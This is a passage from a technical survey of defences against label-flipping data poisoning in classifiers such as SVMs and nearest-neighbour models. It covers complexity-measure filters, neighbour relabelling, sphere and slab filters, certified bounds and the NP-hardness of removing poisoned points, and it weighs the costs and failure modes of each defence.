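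Removing neighbours can make clean points score as low as flipped ones, as the example with a single flip shows. If the filter removes each point along with its nearest neighbour, N3 falls to zero for the flipped point at 3, but also for the clean points at 2 and 5, whose nearest neighbour is the flipped point. No complexity measure could tell the points at 2 and 3 apart, because the filter removes the same pair for both. A filter that dropped every example with a low score would discard two clean points along with the flipped one.

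The number of neighbours, k, also limits the size of the flipped groups the filter can detect. If an attacker flips the labels of a compact group of many more than k + 1 examples, most members have only flipped neighbours. Removing one of them with its k neighbours leaves the rest of the group in place, so the measured complexity barely changes. An attacker who knows k can choose a group large enough to exploit this. Clean examples near a class boundary also look suspicious, even without an attack, because removing them makes the classes easier to separate.

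According to the paper's abstract, which gives no figures, the filter detected attack samples more accurately than an existing sanitisation method on well-known security tasks. Bal and colleagues left the filter out of their later comparison of defences.

### The cost of measuring n times

N2 and N3 both need the distances between all pairs of examples, which take about n² · d operations to compute. A naive filter repeats this for each of the n examples, for a total of about n³ · d. The table shows how long this takes on a slow machine (10¹¹ multiplications a second) and an accelerator (10¹⁴).

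| Training examples | Coordinates | Multiplications | Slow machine | Accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 784 | 7.8 × 10¹¹ | 8 seconds | under 0.01 seconds |
| 60,000 | 784 | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 20 days | 28 minutes |
| 1.28 million | 768 | 1.6 × 10²¹ | 510 years | 6 months |

The objection that complexity filters don't scale to large data holds for the naive version, but almost all of that version's work is repetition. Removing an example doesn't change the distances between the others, and Lorena and colleagues point out that one distance matrix can serve all the neighbour-based measures. Storing the matrix removes the factor d from every repetition and leaves about n³ look-ups. For 60,000 examples, this still means about 2 × 10¹⁴ look-ups and a matrix of 28.8 GB.

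Storing short lists of neighbours saves far more. For N3, the filter can compute all distances once, in blocks, and keep only the k + 2 nearest neighbours of each example. When it removes an example and its k neighbours, predictions can change only for examples whose nearest neighbour was removed. Every example has one nearest neighbour, so each example is, on average, the nearest neighbour of one other. Each removal therefore affects roughly k + 1 predictions, or somewhat more if a few examples are close to many others. Each list always contains a replacement, because at most k + 1 of its k + 2 entries can be removed.

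For k = 10 and 60,000 examples, the whole filter corrects well under a million predictions, plus the bookkeeping to find them. Most of the computation is now the initial distances, which need about 2.8 × 10¹² multiplications. The slow machine does these in 28 seconds, while the naive filter would take it 20 days. N2 works the same way with two lists per example, one for each kind of neighbour. For F1, the filter can keep running totals for every feature and class and subtract the removed examples from them.

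Some measures are harder to update. For those that require a linear SVM, the filter would have to retrain the SVM after each removal. N1, another measure in the survey, uses a minimum spanning tree, the shortest network that links all the examples. Removing points can break the tree into pieces that the filter has to reconnect.

The calculation also shows that the neighbour-based measure, N3, is local. It is an average over examples, and removing a few points changes only the terms for those points and nearby examples. A direct score for each example might do nearly as well. Lorena and colleagues describe one that requires no removals, the share of an example's k nearest neighbours that have a different label.

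### Which measures suffer in high dimensions

N2 depends on the sizes of distances, so distance concentration affects it directly. In the earlier example of two Gaussian classes with 784 independent coordinates, distances between classes are only about 5% longer than distances within them. N2 would be about 0.49 with correct labels and 0.50 with random ones, so flipping labels would barely change it. The random variation in N2 also shrinks, so the filter might still rank examples correctly, but a threshold chosen on low-dimensional data would be useless.

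N3 uses only the order of the distances, so low contrast alone doesn't harm it.

F1 requires no distances between examples, and its running time grows only as n · d. It has a different weakness in many dimensions, because it reflects only the best single feature. In the same Gaussian example, the class means differ by 0.45 in each coordinate, which gives an r of about 0.05 and an F1 of about 0.95 for clean data. That value indicates a very hard problem, although all the coordinates together separate the classes almost perfectly. Lorena and colleagues warn that such measures suit pixels poorly, since the useful information tends to lie in patches of many pixels. A variant called F1v first finds the best direction through all the features, but this adds a term to the running time that grows as d³. That term is trivial at 784 coordinates but reaches about 3 × 10¹⁵ operations at 150,000.

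Measures based on ranges do worse. F2 takes the share of each feature's range in which two classes overlap, and multiplies these shares together. If each of 784 pixels had a 90% overlap, F2 would be about 10⁻³⁶, which would make the problem look very easy. F2 also depends only on the smallest and largest values in each class, so once a few flipped examples have stretched the ranges, further flips may not change it.

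The measures that use a linear classifier can fail completely when there are few examples. In d dimensions, a flat boundary can separate up to d + 1 points in general position under *any* assignment of two labels. With 785 such points and 784 coordinates, a linear classifier could have zero training error on both the poisoned labels and the true ones.

N2 and N3 apply unchanged to any number of classes, so the number of classes matters less for them. The survey computes F2 and the linear measures for each pair of classes and averages the results. With 1,000 classes, there are 499,500 pairs.

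### Detecting an attack on the whole data set

Defences usually reduce accuracy somewhat on clean data, so it helps to know whether the data has been attacked before applying a defence. A 2021 successor to the filter uses a classifier to label entire data sets as "attacked" or "clean" from their complexity measures. If the classifier detects an attack, the defender trains a robust model, and otherwise an ordinary one.

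This version avoids the extra factor of n by measuring each data set only once, which takes about n² · d operations for the neighbour-based measures. Its developers report that the measures clearly separated clean data sets from attacked ones in tests on 70 data sets from two public collections. Most of the 70 are small tables, such as iris, which has 150 flowers with four measurements each, so the tests are weak evidence of how the measures perform on high-dimensional data.

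Combining several measures makes sense for this purpose. *Geometrical Complexity of Classification Problems* compares real problems with randomly labelled ones and finds that groups of problems that overlap heavily on one measure can separate clearly when the measures are combined.

Chang and colleagues built a related detector, Diva, although they say they are the first to connect complexity measures with poisoning. Diva estimates how accurate a model would be if the data were clean, and compares this with the accuracy measured on the data as they are. An attack such as ALFA lowers accuracy on clean test data but leaves the measured accuracy high, whereas random noise tends to lower both.

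To learn the estimate, Chang and colleagues collected many data sets, poisoned them at a range of rates and recorded the complexity measures of each version. They then fitted a ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large coefficients, to predict accuracy on clean test data. Diva flags a new data set if the measured accuracy exceeds the prediction by more than a threshold.

Chang and colleagues tested Diva on ten real two-class data sets, each time training on nine and predicting the tenth. The root-mean-square error of the predictions was 12 percentage points, both under the attack used in training and under ALFA, which was not used in training. On a data set about contraceptive choice, the errors under attack reached 21 to 25 points. Chang and colleagues suggest a threshold of 4.5 points for a model with 90% measured accuracy and a tolerance of 5%, but a prediction that is often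 off by 12 points can't reliably reveal a gap of that size. In their experiments, they instead set the threshold by how many clean data sets it let through.

A test on artificial data compared Diva with a detector that relabels examples by their nearest neighbours and raises an alarm if too many labels change. Both used a threshold meant to pass 98% of clean data sets. Diva's detection rate rose with the poisoning rate, whereas the relabelling detector did worse at high poisoning rates. The relabelling detector also raised far more false alarms than Diva on clean data sets that were hard to classify. Diva's false alarms increased with random label noise.

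### Checking data in batches

Wang, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Data complexity-based batch sanitization method against poison in distributed learning*, consider settings where many participants train on their own data and combine the results. They argue that existing sanitisation methods need too much computation for real-time use in these settings. Their method trains a detector on complexity features and applies it hierarchically to batches of examples before each participant starts training. The defender can retrain the detector when new attacks appear.

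Batching reduces computation because the method only compares examples within the same batch. With batches of b examples, one pass takes about n · b · d operations instead of n² · d. For 60,000 images and batches of 100, this is 600 times fewer operations.

How much a hierarchical search saves beyond that depends on how the attacker spreads the flips. Suppose the search accepts clean batches immediately and examines only suspicious ones more closely. If 0.1% of the labels are wrong and scattered at random, about 90% of batches of 100 contain no flipped label. At 1%, only 37% are clean, and the method must examine most of the data closely. Smaller batches are more often clean, but they make the complexity measures less reliable. A batch of 100 images from ten classes has about ten images per class, so an image's nearest neighbour in the batch may be quite unlike it, which makes the neighbour's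 label weak evidence of whether the image is mislabelled.

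## Relabelling by nearest neighbours

A filter that deletes suspicious examples also throws away their inputs, which a label-flipping attacker never touched. Relabelling keeps the inputs and replaces only the labels. *Deep k-NN for Noisy Labels* (Bahri, Jiang and Gupta, 2020) traces the underlying idea to a 1972 method by Wilson, who discarded training examples that disagreed with their three nearest neighbours. Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018), in *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, correct such examples instead. For each training example, their algorithm takes three steps:

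1. Find the k nearest neighbours among the other training examples, by Euclidean distance.
2. Find the most common label among these neighbours, and the share of them that have it.
3. If this share is at least η, a threshold between 0.5 and 1, give the example that label. Otherwise leave its label alone.

The defender can repeat the procedure until no label changes. It works for any number of classes, although Paudice and colleagues tested it only with two.

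A damaging attack is expected to flip labels far from the class boundary, where a wrong label has the most influence on a linear classifier. Almost all the neighbours of an example flipped there vote to restore its label.

Near the boundary, the same vote overwrites correct labels. If 70% of the examples in a region truly belong to class A and 30% to class B, then with a large k and η = 0.5, A wins nearly every vote and the algorithm relabels the B examples as A. Paudice and colleagues argue that this does little harm, because it should affect both classes about equally and so leave the boundary where it was.

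That is plausible for a straight boundary between classes of similar size, but it doesn't always hold. Bal and colleagues applied the method to clean data in which the two classes form interlocking crescents. An SVM reached 96.8% accuracy without relabelling and 88.1% with it. These data have only two dimensions, so distance concentration can't have caused the drop.

A higher threshold preserves more correct labels near the boundary but also leaves more flipped labels in place. At the lowest setting, η = 0.5, the condition in step 3 is always true for two classes, because the more common label always has at least half of the votes. The algorithm then replaces every label with the neighbours' vote, regardless of the example's own label. In effect, the final classifier learns from the predictions of a nearest-neighbour classifier. Paudice and colleagues used this setting in their main experiments.

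### Tests on 100 training examples

Paudice and colleagues ran their experiments on three data sets with two classes each: measurements of breast tumours, images of the digits 1 and 7, and emails. They randomly split each data set ten times, with 100 examples for training, 100 for validation and the rest for testing. They trained a linear classifier with the hinge loss, which SVMs use.

| Data set | Features | Examples | Error at 20% poisoning, relative to clean data | Error after relabelling |
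|---|---|---|---|---|
| BreastCancer | 30 | 569 | 2.8 times | similar to clean data |
| MNIST, 1 against 7 | 784 | 13,007 | 6.0 times | slightly above clean data |
| Spambase | 54 | 4,100 | 4.5 times | similar to clean data |

Relabelling removed most of the damage but slightly raised the error when there was no attack. On MNIST, the neighbours' votes were good enough despite the high dimension of the data, with only 100 raw images of 784 pixels each to compare, though ones and sevens are fairly easy to tell apart.

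To choose k, Paudice and colleagues tried different values and compared the results on the validation set, which they assumed the attacker couldn't reach. They consider a small trusted set realistic, since a defender can check some data by hand before deploying a system. In these experiments, though, the trusted set was as large as the training set. A defender with 100 trusted labels could train on those instead, and the paper doesn't report how well that works.

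The defender needs some way to choose k, because the best value depends on the unknown poisoning rate. On BreastCancer, larger values of k worked better when the attacker had flipped many labels, while smaller ones were slightly better with few flips or none. The results were more sensitive to the threshold η than to k. With k = 10, raising η made the defence less effective, and lowering it increased the error on clean data slightly.

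### The greedy attack and its cost

The training sets were so small because of the attack, not the defence. Paudice and colleagues chose the flips with a greedy algorithm:

1. Take every training example whose label is still unflipped. Flip it alone, retrain the classifier and measure its loss on a validation set.
2. Keep the flip that caused the highest loss and undo the others.
3. Repeat until the budget of r flips runs out.

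The first round retrains the classifier n times, the second n − 1 times, and so on. The total is

n + (n − 1) + … + (n − r + 1) = rn − r(r − 1)/2.

The attack needs 1,810 retrainings to flip 20 labels among 100 examples. To flip 20% of the labels on all 13,007 images of ones and sevens, it needs about 30 million, each on 130 times as many examples. If training on 100 images took a millisecond and the time grew in proportion to the number of images, the attack would take about two seconds on the small set and 46 days on the full one. The defence needs about 1.3 × 10¹¹ multiplications to compare all pairs of the 13,007 images, which takes the slow machine from the earlier examples just over a second.

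These experiments therefore don't show whether relabelling works on large data sets. A faster attack such as ALFA would have allowed larger tests.

Like other published attacks, the greedy search can fail to find the most damaging set of flips. Because it adds one flip at a time, it can miss flips that do little harm separately but a lot together. It also measures the damage to an undefended classifier, so the attacker doesn't adapt to the defence. Paudice and colleagues acknowledge that detecting attack points that work together would require more advanced methods.

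### Why a larger k helps against random flips

Suppose an example lies deep inside its class and the attacker has flipped each label there independently with probability p. The neighbours' vote goes wrong if more than half of the k neighbours have flipped labels. For odd k, the probability of this is

Σ C(k, j) pʲ (1 − p)ᵏ⁻ʲ, summed over all j greater than k/2.

| k | Wrong votes at p = 20% | Wrong votes at p = 40% |
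|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 40% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 32% |
| 11 | 1.2% | 25% |
| 21 | 0.1% | 17% |

With k = 1 and η = 0.5, relabelling does not help on average, because it replaces each label with one just as likely to be wrong. Larger values of k help as long as p is below one half. Gao, Yang and Zhou (2016), in *On the Resistance of Nearest Neighbor to Random Noisy Labels*, prove a general version of this for two classes. If both classes have the same flip rate, below one half, the error of a k-nearest-neighbour classifier approaches the lowest possible error as n and k grow, provided that k/n approaches zero.

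Unequal flip rates change this. If 30% of class B's labels become A and none change the other way, a place where A's true share is s has an observed share of 0.7s + 0.3. The vote therefore picks the wrong class wherever A's true share is between about 29% and 50%, and a larger k makes this mistake more likely. Gao and colleagues propose estimating the two flip rates and reversing the votes in this range, but their method assumes that each class has the same flip rate everywhere, which an attacker can easily prevent.

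Their error bound gets much worse in high dimensions. One of its terms is 5√d · (k/n)^(1/(d+1)), multiplied by a constant that measures how quickly the class probabilities change across the input space. For n = 60,000 examples, d = 784 coordinates and k = 10, this term is about 138 times the constant. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound is useless here unless the class probabilities hardly vary.

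Experiments are more encouraging than the bound. In *The Resistance to Label Noise in K-NN and CNN*, Drory, Avidan and colleagues (2018) derived a formula for the accuracy of nearest-neighbour classifiers under random label noise, for any number of classes. It sums the probabilities of all outcomes in which the correct label gets more votes than any other. On MNIST, using distances between raw pixels, the formula closely matched the measured accuracy.

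With more than two classes, the correct label can win with less than half of the votes. If the noise replaces 60% of the labels with random ones from ten classes, about 46% of the neighbours still have the correct label and only 6% have each of the others. But the relabelling rule's threshold is at least 0.5, so with a large k the correct label would usually fall short and most wrong labels would stay.

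### When wrong labels hold a local majority

An attacker can concentrate the flips instead of scattering them. Suppose 30 evenly spaced points in a row all belong to class A, and the attacker relabels points 13, 14, 16 and 17 as B. With k = 4 and η = 0.75, the algorithm restores points 13 and 17, because three of their four neighbours are labelled A. Points 14 and 16 have two neighbours of each label, so they keep the wrong label. Point 15 had the correct label, but all four of its neighbours are labelled B, so the algorithm relabels it as B, and running the algorithm again doesn't change any labels.

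In larger groups, relabelling can leave more wrong labels than the attacker created. Suppose the attacker flips 60 randomly chosen labels in a compact group of 100 examples. If an example's neighbours all belong to the group, the correct label has a majority among them only 25% of the time with k = 11 and 17% with k = 21, the same rates as for the wrong label at p = 40% in the table above. Ignoring effects at the edge of the group, relabelling with η = 0.5 leaves about 75 of the 100 labels wrong with k = 11 and 83 with k = 21, so a larger k makes the damage worse here.

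A much larger k would help if the group lies among other examples of its true class. Once the neighbours include the whole group, the correct labels need to outnumber the 60 wrong ones, which takes a k above 120. But a vote that large can also wrongly relabel small groups of correctly labelled examples that lie inside another class.

With a fixed k, a targeted attack needs to flip a smaller share of the labels as the training set grows. Six flips give the attacker a majority among ten neighbours, which is 6% of the labels in a set of 100 examples but 0.01% in a set of 60,000. However, the six flips also affect a smaller region of the input space when the data are dense.

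Drory and colleagues found that a neural network's predictions follow the most common label among nearby training examples, so wrong labels do more harm when concentrated than when scattered. When the researchers changed 20% of MNIST's labels at random, a network still reached almost 100% accuracy. They then divided each class into clusters and gave every image in one cluster the same wrong label. With 20% of the labels changed this way, accuracy fell to about 80%, as expected if test images in clean regions get the right label and those in the poisoned regions, about 20% of the total, get the wrong one. Nearest-neighbour relabelling would leave most of these wrong labels in place, since an image inside a poisoned cluster has neighbours with the same wrong label.

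Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, used this weakness to attack chosen groups within the data. Their attacker adds mislabelled examples from the target group instead of changing existing labels. By adding 126 images, they raised the error on one group in CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, to 74%, while accuracy on everything else stayed about the same. They also proved that no defence is possible for learners that give each group a single label, which under their assumptions include nearest-neighbour classifiers. *Fragile Giants* (2024) gives a version of the proof for flipped labels, where the attacker must flip more than half of the group's labels.

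Bahri, Jiang and Gupta worked out how close together the wrong labels can be before the vote becomes unreliable. They prove that if k is within a certain range, neighbours' votes will, with high probability, identify exactly the wrong labels outside the regions where the classes overlap, whatever pattern the attacker chooses. The lower end of the range grows with log n. The upper end is at most a constant times n · Sᴰ, where S is the smallest distance between two corrupted examples and D is the number of dimensions. The power of D appears because the number of clean examples within distance S of a point is proportional to n · Sᴰ, and these have to outvote the corrupted ones.

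If the attacker halves S, this limit on k falls to a quarter of its value in two dimensions and to about a millionth in 20. If S is small enough, no value of k satisfies both conditions. The theorem gives sufficient conditions, so the vote may still work outside the range, but in a simulation by Bahri and colleagues, accuracy fell as the spacing between mislabelled points shrank. They combined 100 clean points in the plane with 100 mislabelled points on a square grid and classified new points with k = 10.

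One possible countermeasure is to flag an example if the majority label among its k nearest neighbours differs from the majority among its 2k nearest neighbours. Gulciftci and Gursoy (2025), in *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models*, tested this check against an attack that adds a tight cluster of artificial inputs, all with the same wrong label. It was the weakest of the four defences they tested, mostly because of false alarms. Applied to a group of s flipped labels in the middle of their true class, the check would flag the central examples if s is between k/2 and k, but an attacker able to flip more than k labels could get past it.

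An adaptive attacker can also target the neighbours' vote. *Geometric Algorithms for k-NN Poisoning* (2023) presents an algorithm that chooses which labels to flip to attack a nearest-neighbour classifier, with a guarantee on how close it comes to the best attack. With two classes and η = 0.5, relabelling uses such a classifier to set the training labels, so the attack would apply almost directly. In Bal and colleagues' tests on film reviews, the attack didn't target the vote, yet at 40% poisoning an SVM was less accurate with relabelling than with no defence.

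### Spreading trusted labels

A defender who has some labels that are known to be correct does not have to rely on the suspicious ones in the vote. Taheri, Javidan and colleagues (2019) built two defences on this idea for classifying Android apps as malware or harmless, described in *On Defending Against Label Flipping Attacks on Malware Detection Systems*. They used 60% of each data set for training, 20% as a trusted validation set and 20% for testing.

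Their label-based defence uses two methods that spread labels through a graph. The graph links each example only to its nearest neighbours, which avoids storing a table of all pairs. In label propagation, the trusted examples keep their labels, and every other example repeatedly takes a weighted average of its neighbours' labels until the values settle. Label spreading is similar but lets the trusted labels shift a little, which makes it more tolerant of noise. The defence also trains a neural network on the trusted examples. Each training example's new label comes from a vote between the two graph methods, the network and its existing label. The four votes can tie, and the published algorithm has no rule for ties.

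The second defence, based on clustering, predicts the training labels with a network trained on the trusted set. It then adds one training example at a time to that set and recomputes four measures of how well the labels match a clustering. If their sum changes by no more than 0.1, the defence accepts the example. This test looks far too lenient, because adding one example to a trusted set of several thousand apps changes such measures by a few thousandths at most, so nearly every example would pass. The defence's results therefore probably depend mostly on the network's predictions.

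The attack in these experiments grouped the apps into two clusters and flipped the labels of apps that fitted the other cluster better than their own. The table shows the share of malware that the classifier missed on Drebin, a collection of 118,505 apps, for three kinds of app features. Intents are messages between the components of an app.

| Features | Attack, no defence | Nearest-neighbour relabelling | Label-based defence | Clustering-based defence |
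|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | 10.7% | 5.0% | 2.2% | 1.4% |
| System calls (API) | 16.6% | 10.8% | 6.6% | 2.5% |
| Intents | 49.2% | 39.1% | 10.2% | 2.0% |

Averaged over feature types, accuracy on the three data sets was 95% to 98.5% with the clustering-based defence and 77% to 80% with nearest-neighbour relabelling. Taheri and colleagues attribute the gap to the overlap between the two classes, where relabelling can't tell flipped labels from correct ones. Their attack picks apps between the two clusters, and those apps may well be in the overlap.

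However, the comparison favours the new defences because they learn directly from trusted labels, whereas the relabelling algorithm uses only the poisoned ones. The trusted set was a third the size of the training set. As in Paudice and colleagues' experiments, there is no comparison with a classifier trained on the trusted examples alone.

Relabelling was the fastest of the three defences. On Drebin's intents, it took 211 seconds on an eight-core desktop computer, compared with 282 for the clustering-based defence and 964 for the label-based one. When Taheri and colleagues kept only the 300 most useful features, the times fell to 5, 11 and 105 seconds. They state that the running time of both new defences grows as n³, where n is the number of training examples, which would rule out large data sets. But they derive this from a formula for the neural network that counts filters and layer sizes,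 not training examples. With a fixed number of passes through the data, the training time of such a network grows only in proportion to n.

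## Outlier removal in high dimensions: bounds, hardness and intrinsic dimension

Nearest-neighbour methods compare each example with the examples around it. A simpler filter discards examples that lie too far from the centre of their class. This takes about n · d operations for n examples in d dimensions, so the filter is practical for large datasets. A high number of dimensions can still be an obstacle, and several theorems help to explain when.

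### Spheres and slabs

In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) analysed two filters of this kind for binary classification. Here μ_y is the centroid (the average input) of the class given by an example's label, and μ_−y is that of the other class.

- **Sphere filter:** keep the example if ‖x − μ_y‖ ≤ t_y, so that everything outside a sphere around the centroid goes.
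- **Slab filter:** keep the example if |⟨x − μ_y, μ_y − μ_−y⟩| ≤ s_y. This measures how far the example lies from its centroid along the line through both centroids, and ignores every other direction.

The defender chooses the thresholds t_y and s_y, for instance so that the filters discard a fixed share of the data.

The earlier example of two Gaussian classes with 784 independent coordinates shows how the filters differ. The centroids are 12.6 apart. A correctly labelled point lies about 28 from its centroid, with a standard deviation of 0.7. A flipped point lies about 30.7 from the centroid of its labelled class, so the sphere filter can catch most flipped labels. With 78,400 coordinates and the same gap between the centroids, the two distances would be 280.0 and 280.3, and the sphere filter would be nearly useless. The slab filter avoids this problem because it measures distance only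 along the line between the centroids, where correctly labelled points have a standard deviation of 1 and flipped points lie 12.6 away, whatever the number of coordinates. These figures assume that the defender knows where the centroids are.

### A bound on the damage

Steinhardt and colleagues wanted a limit on the harm that any attack could do, including attacks that nobody has thought of. Their attacker adds εn examples to n clean ones and may choose both the inputs and the labels. The filter accepts only examples in some region F, and the defender trains an SVM on what remains. For any model θ, define

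U(θ) = average loss of θ on the clean data + ε · (largest loss of θ on any example in F).

The loss here is the hinge loss, which is zero for examples on the correct side of the boundary by a large enough margin and at least 1 for misclassified examples.

Training finds the model with the lowest total loss on the clean and poisoned data together. That total can't exceed the total for θ, which is at most U(θ) because θ's loss on each poisoned example is no more than its largest loss on any point in F. The trained model's loss on the clean data alone is no higher than its total loss. U(θ) is therefore an upper bound on the trained model's clean loss for every choice of θ, and the defender can look for the θ that makes this bound smallest. Suppose some model has an average loss of 0.03 on clean data and a loss of at most 2 on any accepted example. If 3% poisoned data is added, the trained model's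 average clean loss can't exceed 0.03 + 0.03 × 2 = 0.09. Since each misclassified example has a loss of at least 1, the error rate on the clean data is at most 9%.

The bound is approximate because it assumes that a low loss on the clean training data means a low loss on test data, and that the filter doesn't discard clean examples that matter. The second assumption is needed because the calculation includes every clean example, even those the filter would remove. The defender also needs clean data to compute the bound, so it can be used to compare filters at the design stage but not to certify a model trained on data of unknown quality.

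To minimise U, the algorithm repeatedly finds the accepted example with the highest loss and adjusts the model to reduce U. The examples it finds also form an attack. When the region F is fixed, the training loss under this attack approaches the bound as the data set grows, so the bound is nearly tight for training loss.

### Why the images resisted and the reviews did not

Steinhardt and colleagues combined the two filters and tested them on image and text data. Dogfish contains photographs of dogs and fish, each represented by 2,048 numbers from a trained network. IMDB contains film reviews in bag-of-words form, with one coordinate for each of 89,527 words. The table gives the SVM's test error under their strongest attacks, first with a filter that uses the true centroids and then with one that estimates them from the poisoned data.

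| Data set | Examples | Coordinates | Poisoned data added | Error without attack | True centroids | Estimated centroids |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 against 7 | 13,007 | 784 | 30% | 1% | at most 4% | 40% |
| Dogfish | 1,800 | 2,048 | 30% | 1% | at most 4% | 22% |
| IMDB | 25,000 | 89,527 | 3% | 12% | 23% | – |

With the true centroids, the bound on the error was 7% for the digits and 10% for Dogfish, even with 30% poisoned data. On IMDB, 3% poisoned data nearly doubled the error. Enron, a set of emails with a vocabulary of 5,166 words, was also much easier to damage than the images.

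Steinhardt and colleagues attribute this to IMDB's many irrelevant words, which enlarge the region that the filter accepts without moving the classes further apart. The same happens in the Gaussian example, where the sphere's radius grows from about 28 in 784 dimensions to about 300 in 89,527, while the gap between the centroids stays at 12.6. An attacker can place a point hundreds of units from the centroid, in a direction that the slab filter ignores, and a linear classifier will shift towards it.

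Dogfish has more coordinates than examples and was still hard to attack, so a large d doesn't by itself make a data set easy to attack. Its coordinates come from a network that already separates the classes, whereas most words in a review carry little information about whether the reviewer liked the film.

The last column of the table shows a different weakness. An attacker who adds enough points can shift the estimated centroids, which rotates the slab and lets in points that the original filter would have rejected. Both image sets remained safe with up to 5% poisoned data. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019) considers defenders who build the same two filters from a clean starting set, so the attacker knows the filter but can't move it. This requires a supply of trusted data.

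### Attackers who know the filter

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, went on to test adaptive attackers against five filters. Besides the sphere and the slab, they included filters that discard examples with

- a high training loss,
- a large distance to their nearest neighbours, or
- a large component outside the main directions of variation.

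Each filter removed the most suspicious 5% of each class, and the attacker could add points equal to 3% of the training set. Older attacks, which were not designed to evade filters, failed. The new attacks raised a linear SVM's error from 3% to 24% on Enron and from 12% to 29% on IMDB, whichever of the five filters the defender used.

The attacks exploit two weaknesses. Filters that react to a few nearby examples accept poisoned points that sit close together, because each makes the others look normal. Filters based on centroids are harder to fool this way, but their limits are known, and the attacker can search within them for the most harmful points. Koh and colleagues point out that anomaly detectors are good at finding odd examples that arise independently, whereas an attacker's examples don't. They also found that stronger regularisation can make a model easier to attack. This is a reason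 for caution about the 2011 kernel correction, which amounts to extra regularisation.

### What carries over to flipped labels

These attackers invent whole examples. An attacker who can only flip labels must use existing inputs, and the flipped examples must still pass the filter. Steinhardt and colleagues included a simple attack that inserts copies of clean examples with the opposite label, and it did much less damage than their own. The large error increases on Enron and IMDB are therefore weak evidence about label poisoning. A carefully chosen set of flips could do more harm than that simple attack, but neither paper tested one.

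The bound carries over to label flipping in a weaker form. The original argument covers only the addition of wrong examples, but flipping a label also removes a correct one. The argument still limits the errors on the examples whose labels the attacker didn't flip. If the attacker flips r of n labels, the model can at worst misclassify all r of those inputs as well, so the bound on the error rate rises by r/n. With 3% of the labels flipped, a bound of 7% becomes 10%.

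Flipped labels also move the estimated centroids. If a random share q of each class has the wrong label, the gap between the centroids shrinks to 1 − 2q times its original size, but the line through them keeps its direction and the slab filter still works. An attacker who chooses which labels to flip can change the direction of the line.

Two of the five filters can't detect label flips. As Koh and colleagues define them, the nearest-neighbour filter and the one based on the main directions of variation compute their scores from the inputs alone, so changing a label doesn't change the scores.

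### Choosing what to remove is NP-complete

If the attacker has corrupted z examples, a defender could look for the set of z examples whose removal gives the SVM the widest margin, instead of scoring examples one by one. Ding, Yang and Huang (2020), in *Defending Support Vector Machines against Poisoning Attacks*, proved that finding this set is NP-complete even for a very simple kind of SVM. The proof also appears in the 2021 published version, *Defending SVMs against Poisoning Attacks*.

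The simple kind of one-class SVM, the hard-margin version, finds the flat boundary farthest from the origin that still has every example on its far side. The margin is the distance from the origin to this boundary.

The proof translates a known hard problem, 3-SAT, into this one. A 3-SAT formula has v true-or-false variables and a list of clauses, such as "A or not-B or C", with three terms each. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of truth values makes every clause true. The translation uses v + 1 coordinates, one for each variable and one extra:

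1. For each coordinate, add a pair of opposite points, with 1 and −1 in that coordinate and 0 elsewhere.
2. For each clause, add a point with α in the coordinates of its plain variables, −α in those of its negated variables and 3α in the extra coordinate. Here α is any constant above ½.
3. Let the defender discard v + 1 points, and ask whether the margin can reach 1/√(v + 1).

The origin lies midway between the two points of each opposite pair, so no boundary can have both on its far side. The defender must therefore discard one point from each of the v + 1 pairs, which leaves no discards for the clause points. The remaining points give a truth assignment, with 1 for true and −1 for false.

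The best boundary for the remaining pair points alone has a margin of 1/√(v + 1). A clause point with h true terms lies at a distance of 2hα/√(v + 1) from the origin in the direction of that boundary. Because α is above ½, one true term is enough to clear the margin, while a clause with no true terms lies at distance 0 and falls short of it. This assumes that the defender keeps the positive point in the extra coordinate, since keeping the negative one would put every clause point at 0 or below. The margin can therefore reach 1/√(v + 1) exactly when some assignment makes the whole formula true.

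With α = 1, the clause "A or not-B or C" has the point (1, −1, 1, 3), and the target margin is ½. If A and B are true and C is false, one term is true and the point lies at distance 1, which is far enough. If B is true and A and C are false, no term is true and the distance is 0, which is less than the margin.

The result also applies to mislabelled data, even though a one-class SVM has no labels. For a linear classifier whose boundary passes through the origin, an input x with label −1 imposes the same condition as the input −x with label +1. So each opposite pair, x and −x, is equivalent to a single input that appears twice with contradictory labels, and the defender has to work out which label to trust.

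The theorem concerns exact answers in the worst case. Ding and colleagues also rule out a fully polynomial-time approximation scheme, an algorithm that gets within any chosen fraction ε of the best margin in time polynomial in both n and 1/ε. They say this rules out a polynomial-time approximation for any given ε, but their proof doesn't show that. In their construction, the best margins for satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas are only guaranteed to differ by about 1/(24α²(v + 1)) of the margin. For 100 variables and α = 1, that is 0.04%, so a polynomial-time algorithm accurate to within 1% might still exist.

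The difficulty also depends on the dimension, because the construction needs a new coordinate for every variable. If the number of coordinates, d, is fixed, at most d of the remaining examples determine the best boundary, so the defender can try every set of up to d examples. For 1,000 examples, there are about 500,000 such sets in two dimensions and about 10²³ in ten.

### Doubling dimension and the DBSCAN filter

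Because the exact problem is so hard, Ding and colleagues filter the data with DBSCAN instead. They run it on each labelled class separately and keep only the largest cluster in each, whereas Curie clusters all the inputs together. An example with a flipped label is unlike most inputs in its new class, so it should end up as noise or in a small cluster.

This works if the clean examples of a class are dense enough to form one cluster. The number of examples needed depends on the data's doubling dimension, which is the smallest number ρ such that the data inside any ball can be covered by at most 2^ρ balls of half the radius. On a line, two intervals of half the length cover an interval, so ρ is 1. Covering a disc in the plane takes seven discs of half the radius, so ρ is log₂ 7, or about 2.8. If images with 150,000 pixels all lie on a flat two-dimensional surface, their doubling dimension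 is no larger than that of points in a plane.

The sampling theorem assumes that the clean examples are random draws from a connected region. It gives a number of examples that is enough, with constant probability, for every ball of radius δ inside the region to contain more than minPts of them. Let X be slightly more than the region's diameter divided by δ. For evenly spread data, n has to exceed both of these, up to constants and logarithms:

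minPts · X^ρ and ρ · X^(2ρ) / ε^(ρ + 2),

where ε is a small tolerance on distances, below 1/8. Uneven data need more. The number of coordinates, d, appears in neither expression.

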